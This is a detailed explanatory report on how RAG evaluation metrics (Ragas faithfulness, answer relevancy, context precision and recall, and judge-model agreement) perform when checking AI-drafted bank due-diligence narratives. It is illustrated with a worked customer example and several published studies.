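The procedure has three steps. First, the judge model receives the investigator's request and the draft, with an instruction to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". For example, "The money came from three senders, and receipts were fifty times the expected level" becomes two statements, so one can pass even if the other fails. The request is included because some answers, such as "Yes, in May", can't be checked without the question.

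Next, the judge model receives the retrieved context and the list of statements. For each statement, it must write a brief explanation before answering Yes or No to whether the context supports it. A language model produces text in order, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

Finally, a program counts the verdicts and divides:

F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge model marked as supported.

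A language model can make mistakes in every step of the scoring except the final division that produces the score. To reject "fifty times", the judge model must find the $80,000 in Harbour Tile's profile, add up 14 transfers and divide one figure by the other, the same arithmetic the drafting model got wrong.

### How well the scores matched human readers

To test the method, Es and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, so that their model, a version of GPT-3.5, could not have learned about them in training. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a question from the opening section and then answered it twice, once with access to the section and once without. Two people judged which answer was more faithful to the page. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the others by discussion.

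In 95% of the pairs, the Ragas score was higher for the answer the people had chosen. Es and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. When they asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, its ratings agreed with the people in 72% of pairs. When they asked it to pick the more faithful answer directly, it agreed in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Splitting the answer into statements, as Ragas does, evidently helped a model of that generation a good deal.

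The test was easy, though, because a model that answers from memory about an event after its training ended will probably get a lot wrong, so the two answers in a pair should differ widely. A bank's drafts all come from retrieved records, and a good draft and a bad one may differ by a single digit. Choosing the better of two answers is also weak evidence that the score itself is accurate. A method can rank a pair correctly and still be wrong to score 90% of the claims in the better answer as supported.

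*ragR* (2026) presents a version of the Ragas metrics for the programming language R and tests it against two human annotators on three document collections. The annotators agreed closely with each other, and the automatic scores generally agreed with them. Larger gaps appeared in identifying unsupported statements, which gives some reason for concern because that task matters most to a bank.

### The current version

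Ragas had reached version 0.4.3 by November 2026, and the *Faithfulness* page of its current documentation gives the same formula as in 2023. In the page's example, the source calls Albert Einstein German-born and gives his birthday as 14 March 1879. Ragas splits the answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" into two claims. The claim about the place passes and the claim about the date fails, so the score is 0.5.

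For each statement, the judge model now returns a 1 or a 0 with a written reason, so a reviewer can see which claim failed and why. In one example in Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics*, the context describes machine learning as a field within artificial intelligence. The statement that machine learning uses statistical techniques is true but gets a 0 because the context doesn't mention them.

Users can also rewrite both prompts and supply examples from their own field. According to the same guide, well-chosen prompts can raise the accuracy of metrics like this by 10–20%. The guide includes wording for a stricter check, under which a claim passes only if the context states it directly. In a due-diligence narrative, a judge model applying that check could reject a correct total. The figure of $412,500 is the sum of 14 transfers and may not appear in any single record.

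Two banks that both report a Ragas faithfulness of 0.95 may have used different judge models, instructions and examples. Readers can't compare the two figures without those details.

### Scoring the Harbour Tile draft

The Harbour Tile draft scores 8 out of 10 (0.80) against the retrieved context, losing points for the fifty-fold multiple and the failed explanation. It scores 7 out of 10 against the full file because the sanctions claim also fails. The missing invoices affect neither score because the formula counts only the claims a draft makes.

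Ragas can compute the first of these scores but not the second, because someone would have to give the judge model the clearance note and the invoices. If a bank's system could find those documents, it would already have given them to the drafting model.

DeepEval, a rival package, has a metric with the same name that counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved context. Under this more lenient rule, the failed explanation would pass and the draft would score 9 out of 10. The rule is poor for due diligence because the records will contain nothing to contradict a claim such as an invented phone call. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, offers a setting that penalises ambiguous claims, which may close some of the gap. DeepEval also has a mode in which a separate model, Jev, gives each claim a probability of being truthful. Claims between 0.35 and 0.65 count as borderline,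 and a bank could send them to a reviewer.

The score is also easy to raise without improving the draft much. Deleting the two unsupported claims would make the draft better and bring its score to 8 out of 8, but it would still include the claim that Lindqvist is on a sanctions list and still leave out the invoices. Adding ten true but trivial claims, such as the company's address and the currency of its account, would bring the original draft to 18 out of 20, or 0.90, without correcting any errors.

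### A search that found almost nothing

A study of Swiss company records shows that faithfulness and usefulness can differ widely. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce. An analyst doing EDD on a Swiss company might well consult the gazette, which publishes legal notices about company formations, bankruptcies and changes of management. The data covered seven million records in German, French and Italian, from September 2018 to September 2025.

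Capozzi and Helbing put these records into a graph database of more than five million nodes. GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version) queried the graph with a limited set of tools and could try up to four times before it answered. They compared this system with six others. Three searched the text of the notices, one by matching words, one by similarity of meaning and one by both. The other three were versions of the graph system, each missing a different part: the repeated attempts, the step that decides which tools the model may use for a question, or the names that a language model had extracted from the free text of the notices.

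GPT-5 wrote 300 questions from the graph, and each system answered them. GPT-5 then scored the answers for faithfulness and for information recall, which is the share of the correct answer's main content that appeared in the response.

| System | Faithfulness | Information recall | Unsuccessful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.975 | 0.030 | 94.0% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.905 | 0.066 | 0% |
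| Full graph system | 0.898 | 0.574 | 7.3% |
| Graph, single attempt | 0.894 | 0.388 | 5.3% |
| Graph, all tools always available | 0.887 | 0.581 | 28.0% |
| Words and meaning combined | 0.879 | 0.091 | 81.3% |
| Graph, no extracted names | 0.865 | 0.534 | 33.0% |

An outcome counted as unsuccessful if the logs contained a sign of failure, such as an empty search result, an error or a statement that no answer was available. These signs differed between systems, and none measures whether an answer was right. The search by meaning had a failure rate of zero only because it always returned some text.

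Word matching had the highest faithfulness of the seven systems and the lowest information recall. It gave no answer in 282 of the 300 cases, nearly always because the search had returned nothing. Those responses averaged 0.995 for faithfulness, because a response that amounts to "I found no information" makes no claim about the company that could lack support. The other 18 responses averaged 0.648, below the corresponding figure for every other system, although 18 is a small sample.

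The single-attempt graph system, by contrast, found nothing in 16 of its searches, and the logs contain no case in which it declined to answer. Those 16 responses averaged 0.131 for faithfulness. The score was therefore very low when the system apparently invented its answer, as a bank would want. The non-answers from word matching were honest, and a bank should prefer them to inventions. But faithfulness is misleading as a way to choose between systems, because word matching ranks first even though its search found almost nothing.

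How a scoring method treats an empty answer is partly a matter of convention. Capozzi and Helbing gave GPT-5 the context and the whole answer, without splitting it into statements, and asked for a single number between 0 and 1. This resembles the rating method that did worse in the 2023 test, but uses a far stronger model. Under the original formula, an answer with no statements scores zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This may have caused a fault in an early version of Ragas, which the user aldrinjenson (2024) reported in *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*. Questions that the documents could not answer sometimes produced "nan" instead of a score. A firm's average for the same drafts will depend on whether it drops such cases or counts them as 1.

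Empty answers are only part of the problem, because an answer can be faithful to the retrieved passages and still not be correct. Capozzi and Helbing also wrote 60 questions by hand and verified each answer against the registry's fields and the original notices. This let them score correctness, meaning agreement with the verified answer. The full graph system scored 0.828 for correctness. In a separate run, the search by meaning scored 0.112 for correctness and 0.887 for faithfulness when it retrieved up to 20 passages per question. Its answers mostly kept to the passages it had found, but those passages often did not contain the answer. Retrieving more passages hardly helped, as raising the limit from five to 20 increased correctness only from 0.082 to 0.112 and faithfulness from 0.858 to 0.887.

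To find out how far they could trust GPT-5's scores, Capozzi and Helbing compared 40 of them with human labels of correct, partially correct or incorrect. They chose a mix of high, middling and low scores. The correlation was 0.72. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70. In five of the 40 cases, the score and the label differed by more than half the scale. Capozzi and Helbing conclude that the scores are good enough to compare systems but not to serve as ground truth.

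All 40 of those scores were for correctness. The study contains no human check of the faithfulness scores, so the 0.975 rests on GPT-5's judgement alone. GPT-5 had also written the 300 questions it was marking, and a judge model can have biases. But the main finding does not depend on fine differences in judgement, because "I found no information" plainly contains no invented facts and does not answer the question.

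### Weights, averages and splits

The formula gives every claim the same weight. A ten-claim draft whose only error is the year the customer joined scores 0.90, and so does one whose only error is an invented sanctions listing for the owner.

A bank could instead give each claim a weight w and use

F_w = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if the context supports claim i and 0 if it does not. With a weight of 10 for the sanctions claim and 1 for each of the others, the draft with the wrong year scores 18/19, or 0.95, and the draft with the invented listing scores 9/19, or 0.47. That looks like a clear improvement. But the same weights would raise the Harbour Tile draft from 0.80 to 17/19, or 0.89, because its false sanctions claim counts as supported. Weighting makes the score more sensitive to serious inventions, and it also gives more credit to a serious claim that faithfully repeats a wrong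 record.

Averaging over many drafts also hides how the errors are distributed. Suppose a bank scores 100 drafts of 20 claims each and reports a mean faithfulness of 0.95, which means 100 claims are unsupported. If there is one in every draft, every draft needs a correction. If there are ten in each of ten drafts, half the claims in those drafts are unsupported and the other 90 drafts are clean. The bank should respond quite differently to these two cases. It could tell them apart by the share of drafts with at least one unsupported claim, which is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second, or by the lowest score.

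A faithfulness score prevents unsupported statements only if somebody acts on it, for instance by holding back any draft with a failed claim. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* overstates the metric's effect when it says that it "prevents the model from producing unsupported" statements. A rule that holds back only drafts scoring below 0.90 would release a 20-claim draft with two invented claims, because that draft scores exactly 0.90.

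The score also depends on how the judge model splits the text. The Einstein answer gets 0.5 as two statements and would get 0 as one. In the Harbour Tile draft, "14 transfers totalling $412,500" could be one claim or two, and so could "$398,000 sent to Calder Trading". If the judge model split both, there would be 12 claims with ten supported, and the score would rise from 0.80 to 0.83. If it instead split "When asked, it could not explain the payments" into one claim that somebody asked and another that the company had no explanation, there would be 11 claims with eight supported, and the score would fall to 0.73. If it left out that sentence, the score would be eight out of nine, or 0.89. A bank's scores may therefore change when it switches judge models, even if its drafts are the same.

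### Classifiers, sentence labels and exact matching

There are other ways to check a draft against records. The table shows what each should find in the Harbour Tile draft.

| Check | "Fifty times" | "Could not explain" | Sanctions claim | Missing invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, claim by claim | Found, if it does the arithmetic | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Trained entailment classifier | Uncertain | Found | Missed | Missed |
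| One label per sentence | Found, if the checker does the arithmetic | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Exact matching against the database | Found, if the program recalculates multiples | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An entailment classifier is a model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. Given a passage and a claim, it returns a score for how well the passage supports the claim. Ragas can use Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open classifier to check claims, though a language model still splits the text into those claims. The classifier is free and small enough to run on an ordinary processor, so a bank can do the checking on its own machines. It should be good at spotting a plain contradiction or an added detail, but there is less reason to expect it to add up 14 transfers and divide the total by $80,000.

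Training a checker for the job can improve its assessments. *ARES* (2023) describes a system that uses examples written by a language model to train separate judges for each part of a RAG system, and gives confidence intervals for the scores. Its judges beat Ragas by 59.3 percentage points at assessing whether retrieved passages were relevant and by 14.4 points at assessing whether answers were. Those gains concern relevance, so they don't establish that a trained judge is better at finding unsupported claims.

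Sentence-level labels avoid the splitting problem because people agree more easily on where a sentence ends than on where a claim does. The retrieved context supports five of the seven sentences in the Harbour Tile draft, for a score of 0.71. Four of the seven agree with the full file, for a score of 0.57. A reviewer can see the failed sentences highlighted in the draft. However, one error fails the whole sentence. The three senders are correct, but they appear in the same sentence as "fifty times", so the reviewer has to work out which half is wrong.

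Exact matching needs no judgement about meaning. A program picks out the amounts, dates and account numbers in a draft and looks each one up in the bank's database. It would catch a slip like the transposed account number in one of FinCEN's sample narratives, which a judge model might miss. FAITH scored models' figures in a similar way.

This check can also bypass the retrieved context. Suppose the search had returned only 13 of Harbour Tile's 14 transfers. The draft would report 13, and a judge model comparing it with the prompt would mark that figure as supported. A program that counted the transfers in the database would find 14. For this to work, the bank has to write the calculation into the program. If the bank also stored the outcome of each sanctions alert as a field, and the program looked it up, the same kind of check could catch the claim about Lindqvist.

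A detail can match a record and still be wrong for the sentence it appears in. In one of Capozzi and Helbing's test conversations, the system gave the address of a company's new branch as that of its headquarters. The registry notice contained both addresses, so a program that only looked for the address in the notice would have passed the answer. Dates cause the same problem. When asked whether there was any notice of dissolution or bankruptcy for a company, the system gave 10 December 2020, the date a court opened the bankruptcy. The reference answer gave 17 December, the date the notice appeared. GPT-5 scored the response 0 for information recall, although Capozzi and Helbing treat the earlier date as technically accurate. To handle such cases, a program must read enough of the sentence to identify which date or address it is about.

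## What do answer relevancy and the retrieval scores add?

A draft can stick closely to its records and still fail to answer the request, as most of the word-matching answers about Swiss companies did. Ragas measures this failure with a score called answer relevancy. It also scores the search itself, using context precision, which reflects how much of the retrieved material was needed and how high that needed material ranked, and context recall, which reflects how much of the needed material the search found.

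Of the three, context recall is probably the most useful to a bank, because it can show that a document such as an invoice never reached the model. It also takes the most work, since somebody first has to write down what a good answer contains.

### From the answer back to the question

Answer relevancy rests on the idea that someone who reads only a good answer should be able to guess the question. Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a page of the package's documentation, sets out the steps. The judge model reads the response and writes questions that it would answer, three by default. A second model turns each of these questions, and the user's real one, into an embedding, the same kind of vector that a text search uses. The program then compares each generated question with the real one by cosine similarity. The score is the average:

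AR = (1/N) Σ cos(Eᵢ, E₀)

Here E₀ is the embedding of the real question, Eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th generated question, and N is the number of generated questions.

If a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the system answers only that France is in western Europe, the judge model will write three questions about location and none about the capital, so the score falls. Even a complete answer rarely scores exactly 1, because the generated questions differ in wording from the user's. In the documentation's example, a correct answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.917.

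The formula does not use the records or a correct answer. If the reply had given the wrong year for the Super Bowl, the judge model would probably have written the same questions and the score would have been about the same. Es and colleagues said in 2023 that the metric does not measure whether an answer is true.

The prompt reproduced in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a page from a genetics project, also has the judge model mark an answer as noncommittal if it is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", and gives "I don't know" as an example. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents a program that copies the Ragas method. If the judge model marks the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question, the program sets the score to 0.

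This rule catches empty answers, but it also penalises honest statements that the information is missing. Suppose an investigator asks only how Harbour Tile explained its payments. The reply "The records contain no explanation" is correct given the retrieved context, but it could score 0. The invented reply that the company could not explain the payments when asked would probably score well, because it gives a definite answer. A bank that chose between systems on this score alone would favour systems that guess.

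The evidence that the answer relevancy score matches human opinion is mixed. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write a second, deliberately incomplete answer to each of their 50 questions, and asked people which answer was more relevant. Ragas scores matched these judgements in 78% of pairs, compared with 95% for faithfulness. Es and colleagues attributed the lower figure to the often slight differences between the answers. In *ragR*, the average relevancy scores were 0.88 to 0.95, close to the human averages of 0.96 to 1.00. But the annotators gave full marks to every answer in two of the three experiments, so those two could not test whether the metric distinguishes relevant answers from irrelevant ones.

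*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result from finance, based on 50 questions about Italian asset-management documents. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the human and metric rankings of the answers, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ragas answer relevancy reached 0.15 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge model and 0.23 with GPT-4 Turbo. The human ratings covered correctness as well as relevance, so a metric that ignores correctness was bound to do badly. But a reviewer of a bank's drafts would be rating much the same mixture.

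Ragas also has an answer correctness metric, which compares the answer with a reference answer. It reached 0.53 with GPT-4 Turbo but only 0.05 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a reference answer did not help much when the judge model was weak.

### A request that hardly changes

Answer relevancy was designed for questions, but "Write the EDD narrative" is an instruction, and it is the same for every high-risk customer. A judge model might generate "Why did Harbour Tile's receipts in May 2026 look unusual?" from the Harbour Tile draft. That question has little in common with the instruction, so a good narrative may get a low score, and a worse one that repeats "EDD narrative" several times may score higher.

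Adding the customer's name to the request helps only a little. Suppose the bank has another customer, Harbour Tiling Ltd, which fits bathrooms, and the search returns its records by mistake. The model then writes a fluent account of the wrong company. The judge model generates a question from that account about Harbour Tiling's activity in May 2026, which is nearly identical to the investigator's question about Harbour Tile. The two names differ by only a few letters, so an embedding model may place them close together.

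The best evidence that this can happen comes from telecommunications. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) asked their system 715 questions about technical standards. The system gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, only the top-ranked passage for each question. The researchers split the answers by whether that passage was the right one.

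| Average score | Right passage (502 questions) | Wrong passage (213 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevancy | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Factual correctness, against a reference answer | 0.77 | 0.24 |

When the model was given the wrong passage, factual correctness fell by about two thirds, but answer relevancy barely changed. The model evidently wrote about the subject of the question in both cases. Better models would write better answers, but a wrong answer could still score high on relevancy, because the formula has no term for correctness.

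The choice of embedding model affected the relevancy score far more than the choice of passage. In tests by Roychowdhury and colleagues, answers based on the right passage averaged 0.55 for relevancy with an embedding model adapted to telecommunications text and 0.90 with a general-purpose one. Factual correctness hardly changed. An answer based on the wrong passage could therefore outscore one based on the right passage if the two were scored with different embedding models. A bank's rule that drafts must reach 0.80 for relevancy is meaningful only if it specifies the embedding model, and the threshold may need resetting whenever that model changes.

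Missing facts don't reliably lower the score either. Relevancy falls when part of the question goes unanswered, as in the capital of France example, but the request for a narrative doesn't mention invoices. The judge model would probably write the same three questions about the Harbour Tile draft whether or not the draft mentioned the invoices.

### What the search returned, and in what order

Context precision applies to the records, not the draft. According to Ragas' *Context Precision*, the judge model first decides whether each retrieved passage is relevant. The program then calculates

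Context precision = Σ (Pₖ · vₖ) / R,

where vₖ is 1 if the passage at rank k is relevant and 0 if not, Pₖ is the share of the first k passages that are relevant, and R is the number of relevant passages among those retrieved.

Suppose a search returns five passages and three are relevant. If they rank first, second and fifth, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.87. If they rank third, fourth and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.48, although the model has received the same five passages. An irrelevant passage at the bottom of the list does not lower the score. The score is informative for a text search, where a needed passage that ranks too low may be left out of the prompt. It is less informative for a graph query that returns 14 transfers in date order, because that order does not reflect relevance.

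R counts only passages the search found, so a missing record does not lower the score. A search that returned only Harbour Tile's profile could score 1.

One version of context precision needs no reference answer, because the judge model compares each passage with the system's own response. This is convenient but rather circular. If the draft describes Harbour Tiling instead of Harbour Tile, the records of Harbour Tiling count as relevant, and context precision can be perfect. If the draft describes the right company but relies on the superseded sanctions alert, the alert would also count as relevant.

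### Ten facts about Harbour Tile

To detect a missing record, a score needs some account of what should have been there. Context recall takes it from a reference answer. Ragas' *Context Recall* describes how the judge model splits the reference into claims and checks each against the retrieved context:

Context recall = (reference claims that the retrieved context supports) / (all reference claims)

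A sound narrative about Harbour Tile needs at least ten facts. The draft got seven of them right. The other three are the true ratio of receipts to expected turnover, the clearance of the sanctions alert, and the invoices.

| Facts in the reference | Supported by the retrieved context | Correct in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The seven claims the draft got right | 7 | 7 |
| Receipts were about five times the expected level | 1 | 0 |
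| An analyst cleared the sanctions alert | 0 | 0 |
| The company supplied invoices for ten transfers | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of ten | 8 | 7 |

Context recall is 8/10, or 0.80. The draft's faithfulness was also 0.80, but it lost points for the fifty-fold multiple and the invented explanation. Context recall fell because the clearance note and the invoices never reached the model, which no other score discussed so far would have revealed.

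The last column applies the same check to the draft instead of the records, much as Capozzi and Helbing did with information recall. A bank needs both figures because a model can receive an invoice and leave it out of the narrative. Context recall would then be perfect despite the omission. The gap between eight and seven here comes from the ratio, which the model could have calculated correctly from its records but did not.

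The recall score depends on who writes the reference and which sources they use. Somebody who had read the full file would include the clearance note, but somebody who worked only from the graph would not know it existed. The reference written from the graph would have eight facts, the context would support all eight, and recall would be a perfect 1. A bank also cannot use the score on every draft, because somebody would first have to write the correct narrative for each customer, which would make the draft unnecessary. The score suits a test set of perhaps a few hundred past cases.

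The judge model can also get the comparison wrong. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the reference states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The recall score is given as 1.0, even though the passage doesn't mention the tower. The judge model, GPT-4o mini, may have supplied the missing fact from its general knowledge. It might do the same for a famous company's address, though it could not for a private company's invoices.

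Where records have identifiers, a program can avoid this problem by listing the identifiers that a good answer needs and counting how many the search returned. Ragas also offers this version. It suits a bank well, although a plain count treats each record equally, so 14 transfers affect the score more than one clearance note.

How well recall tracks answer quality also depends on whether the tester counts words or documents. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested metrics from four packages on 96 questions about a French telecommunications business. Recall correlated at 0.35 with human scores of the answers when Brabant counted the words of the needed passages that the search had found, but at only 0.05 when finding any part of the right document was enough. Knowing that the search found the right 200-page EDD file is therefore only weak assurance that the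 answer is good.

One package's recall metric did much better, correlating at close to 0.7 with the human scores. Brabant doubts that it measured retrieval alone. All the answers came from one system, so a metric that only detected easy questions would also have correlated with good answers. Such a metric would give two competing systems identical scores. Brabant recommends testing metrics on at least two systems, and a bank choosing between drafting systems should do this before it trusts any of these numbers.

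### A test on synthetic bank customers

In December 2025, Nie and colleagues computed all four scores for both versions of their due-diligence system, one using a graph of about 10,000 synthetic customers and the other using text search over the same data. About 2% of the customers matched a sanctions list, 1% had links to politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and those close to them), and 5% had at least one alert.

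The 200 questions fell into five levels. The first asked for single facts and the second for direct relationships, such as who shares an address with a customer. The third needed several steps through the graph. The fourth asked about changes over time, such as which accounts had received more than five transfers from high-risk countries in a month. The 30 questions in the fifth asked for short narratives, such as a summary of a customer's risk profile based on transactions, related parties and watchlist matches.

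| Level | System | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Context precision | Context recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single facts | Graph | 0.951 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Text | 0.525 | 0.042 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| 2. Relationships | Graph | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.790 |
| | Text | 0.637 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.140 |
| 3. Several steps | Graph | 0.830 | 0.957 | 0.700 | 0.460 |
| | Text | 0.475 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
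| 4. Change over time | Graph | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.383 | 0.400 |
| | Text | 0.466 | 0.096 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
| 5. Narratives | Graph | 0.865 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.653 |
| | Text | 0.779 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.094 |

On narrative questions, the text search scored 0.779 for faithfulness, not far below the graph's 0.865, but its answer relevancy was only 0.061. A bank that looked only at faithfulness might wrongly conclude that the two systems were nearly equal.

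Ordinary differences in wording rarely produce a figure that low. In the telecommunications test, even answers from the wrong passage never averaged below 0.36. The most likely explanation is that most of the text system's answers were evasive and scored 0. If 28 of the 30 answers scored 0 and the other two scored 0.92, the average would be 0.061. This is an inference, because Nie and colleagues do not report how many answers were evasive. It also fits the fairly high faithfulness, since an answer that says little contains little that could be wrong. If so, answer relevancy was useful here because it showed that the system hardly answered.

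The graph system's relevancy is harder to interpret. It was lowest on narratives, at 0.726. Five of the 30 answers may have been evasive while the rest scored about 0.87, or all 30 may have been adequate but their length made the original question harder to guess.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the graph system "delivers high faithfulness and strong answer relevancy". In a narrative with 25 claims, a faithfulness of 0.865 means that about 3.4 claims lack support, or about 100 across thirty such narratives. If each claim failed independently, only about 3% of the narratives would have no unsupported claims. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share would probably be higher, but a reviewer would still have to expect several unsupported claims in a typical draft. A faithfulness of 0.865 is good for a search assistant whose user checks the answers, but poor for text that a bank intends to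 file.

The calculation also goes somewhat beyond what the study tested, because the study's narrative answers followed a short template (a direct answer, supporting details and key findings) and were not full reports. A longer text would give the model more opportunities for error.

Context recall is more concerning. On narrative questions the system retrieved 65% of what the reference answers needed, so even a perfectly faithful writer would have left out about a third. Recall was 1.00 for customer profiles and 0.90 for sanctions, but 0.08 for transactions. Nie and colleagues attribute the low transaction score to the fine detail of dates and counterparties. The tools may also have contributed, since the one that fetched a customer's transactions covered a set period back from the present, and a question about a different period would have needed a different query. The low score matters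 because FinCEN asks for the dates and amounts of individual transactions in a SAR narrative.

The reference answers may contain the same mistakes as the answers they are used to check. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from facts in the graph, wrote the database queries that produced the reference answers, and then answered the questions as the system under test. If it misunderstood "high-risk transfers" in the same way both times, its wrong answer would match the wrong reference. A person reviewed the reference answers, which should have caught some of these cases. Using a related model to score the answers can also bias the scores, but Nie and colleagues do not name the model that calculated the Ragas scores, so readers cannot check for this.

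The study also took every correct answer from the graph. Harbour Tile's clearance note and invoices were outside its graph, so a test built this way would have given that system full marks for recall. The study's customers were synthetic and had no stray documents outside the graph. Its results support a narrower conclusion than the one in its abstract, namely that for data already in a graph, querying the graph works far better than converting it to text and searching the text.

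### One bank's own documents

FinDoc-RAG, a benchmark built from real bank documents, produced the opposite ranking. In *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents* (2025), Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues describe its more than 600 questions and 46 documents from the Swiss bank UBS, including product descriptions, investment guides, legal policies and brochures. They tested four designs with GPT-4o mini, which also judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

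A plain text search got 69% of the questions right. A design that searches a tree of summaries got 71%, and one that uses a trained network to search a graph got 70%. GraphRAG got 54%, the lowest of the four.

These results are compatible with those of Nie and colleagues because the two graphs were built differently. GraphRAG has a language model read prose, extract people and products from it, and summarise groups of related items. Each step can lose a detail. Nie and colleagues loaded customers and transactions that were already structured, so their graph could keep exact values. A bank may therefore do best with a graph or database for transfers and a text search for policies and correspondence. FinDoc-RAG contains no customer files, so it supports only the suggestion about text search.

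All four designs struggled to combine sources. On 24 questions that needed quotations from at least three documents, their accuracy ranged from 14% to 49%. On the 21 hardest questions, which drew on a whole group of related documents, it ranged from 16% to 48%. The samples are small and the model dates from 2024. Still, a due-diligence narrative nearly always combines several records, so a bank should not judge a drafting system by its accuracy on single facts.

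Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also scored the answers with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in an answer with those of words in the reference. The scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.91 for every design at every level. GraphRAG scored 0.890 on a set of simple questions, where it was right 74% of the time, and 0.904 on the three-document questions, where it was right 14% of the time. Like answer relevancy, BERTScore mostly measures whether a text is about the right subject, which an account of Harbour Tile would be even if its amounts were wrong.

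## How far can a model be trusted to judge another model's draft?

The faithfulness, answer relevancy and context recall metrics all depend on a judge model's verdicts. The best judge models of 2026 agree fairly well with people about whether a short answer is right, but they still miss errors, and their verdicts can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. A bank can reasonably use a judge model to compare versions of its drafting system or to decide which drafts a person reads first, but it should not let one approve a draft for filing.

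### What goes into a judge model

Whoever sets up a judge model has to choose the instruction, the rubric (the list of things to look for and how to mark them), the evidence to include and the form of the answer.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes using GPT-4.1 to judge summaries of financial texts. The model receives the source text, a list of its key facts and the summary. The rubric lists ten kinds of hallucination, including wrong numbers, swapped names, conclusions that go beyond the text, and dropped qualifiers such as "claimed". The model returns a yes-or-no flag, a severity rating and an explanation for each claim. The researchers ran the judge twice and counted a summary as hallucinated if either run flagged it. This rule catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

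A judge model can be given different material for different questions. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged narratives by models from other companies, without being told which model had written each one. To test whether a narrative was clear, the researchers gave the judge only the text and asked whether a certain factor had become more or less important. To test whether it went beyond its evidence, they also supplied the evidence.

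Some systems for drafting suspicious activity reports already include a judge. In the system Naik and colleagues built, a separate component checks each narrative, partly with fixed rules, before an investigator reviews it.

### When 90% agreement is poor

A bank can test a judge model by having a person check the same claims and comparing the verdicts. The share of claims on which they agree is a misleading measure when errors are rare. If the person checks 200 claims and finds that 20 lack support, a judge that passes all 200 will agree with the person on 90% of them without catching a single unsupported claim.

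| | Judge model: supported | Judge model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| Person: unsupported | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

The two agree on 180 of the 200 claims, or 90%, but the judge model missed 16 of the 20 errors. A program that marked every claim as supported would also have reached 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

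κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two verdicts were unrelated. The person marks 90% of claims as supported and the judge model marks 96%, so by chance both would mark a claim as supported 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of the time and as unsupported 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the time. Adding these gives a p_e of 0.868, so kappa is 0.032/0.132, or 0.24. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the program that passes everything gets 0.

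Another common measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of errors that the judge catches (here 20%) and the share of sound claims that it passes (98%). In this example it is 59%, while guessing would score 50%.

*Fin-RATE* (2026) reports that a panel of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B agreed with human scores about 89% to 90% of the time on questions about company filings. That may be very good or rather poor, depending on how many of the answers were wrong. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still gives missed errors and false alarms the same weight, so a bank should also ask how many errors the judge missed.

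### Hard cases and labelled examples

An older test shows how badly judges can do when the easy cases are removed. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries by ten language models and kept those on which popular hallucination detectors disagreed most. Some source passages were traps, such as one that combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, much like the two Maria Lindqvists. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, then marked the hallucinations in 660 summaries.

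The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo with a plain prompt, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-4o reached 56%. These figures are now out of date, and they never described ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the obvious cases. The annotators also found the work hard. When they worked independently, their agreement beyond chance was sometimes as low as zero, and it rose only after they discussed their differences.

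*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with a method called FaithJudge. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries. A model judging one summary also sees the other nine, with human annotators' marks showing which words were hallucinated and why. With these examples, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 84% balanced accuracy on the clear-cut cases, compared with 69% for the best result with an ordinary prompt.

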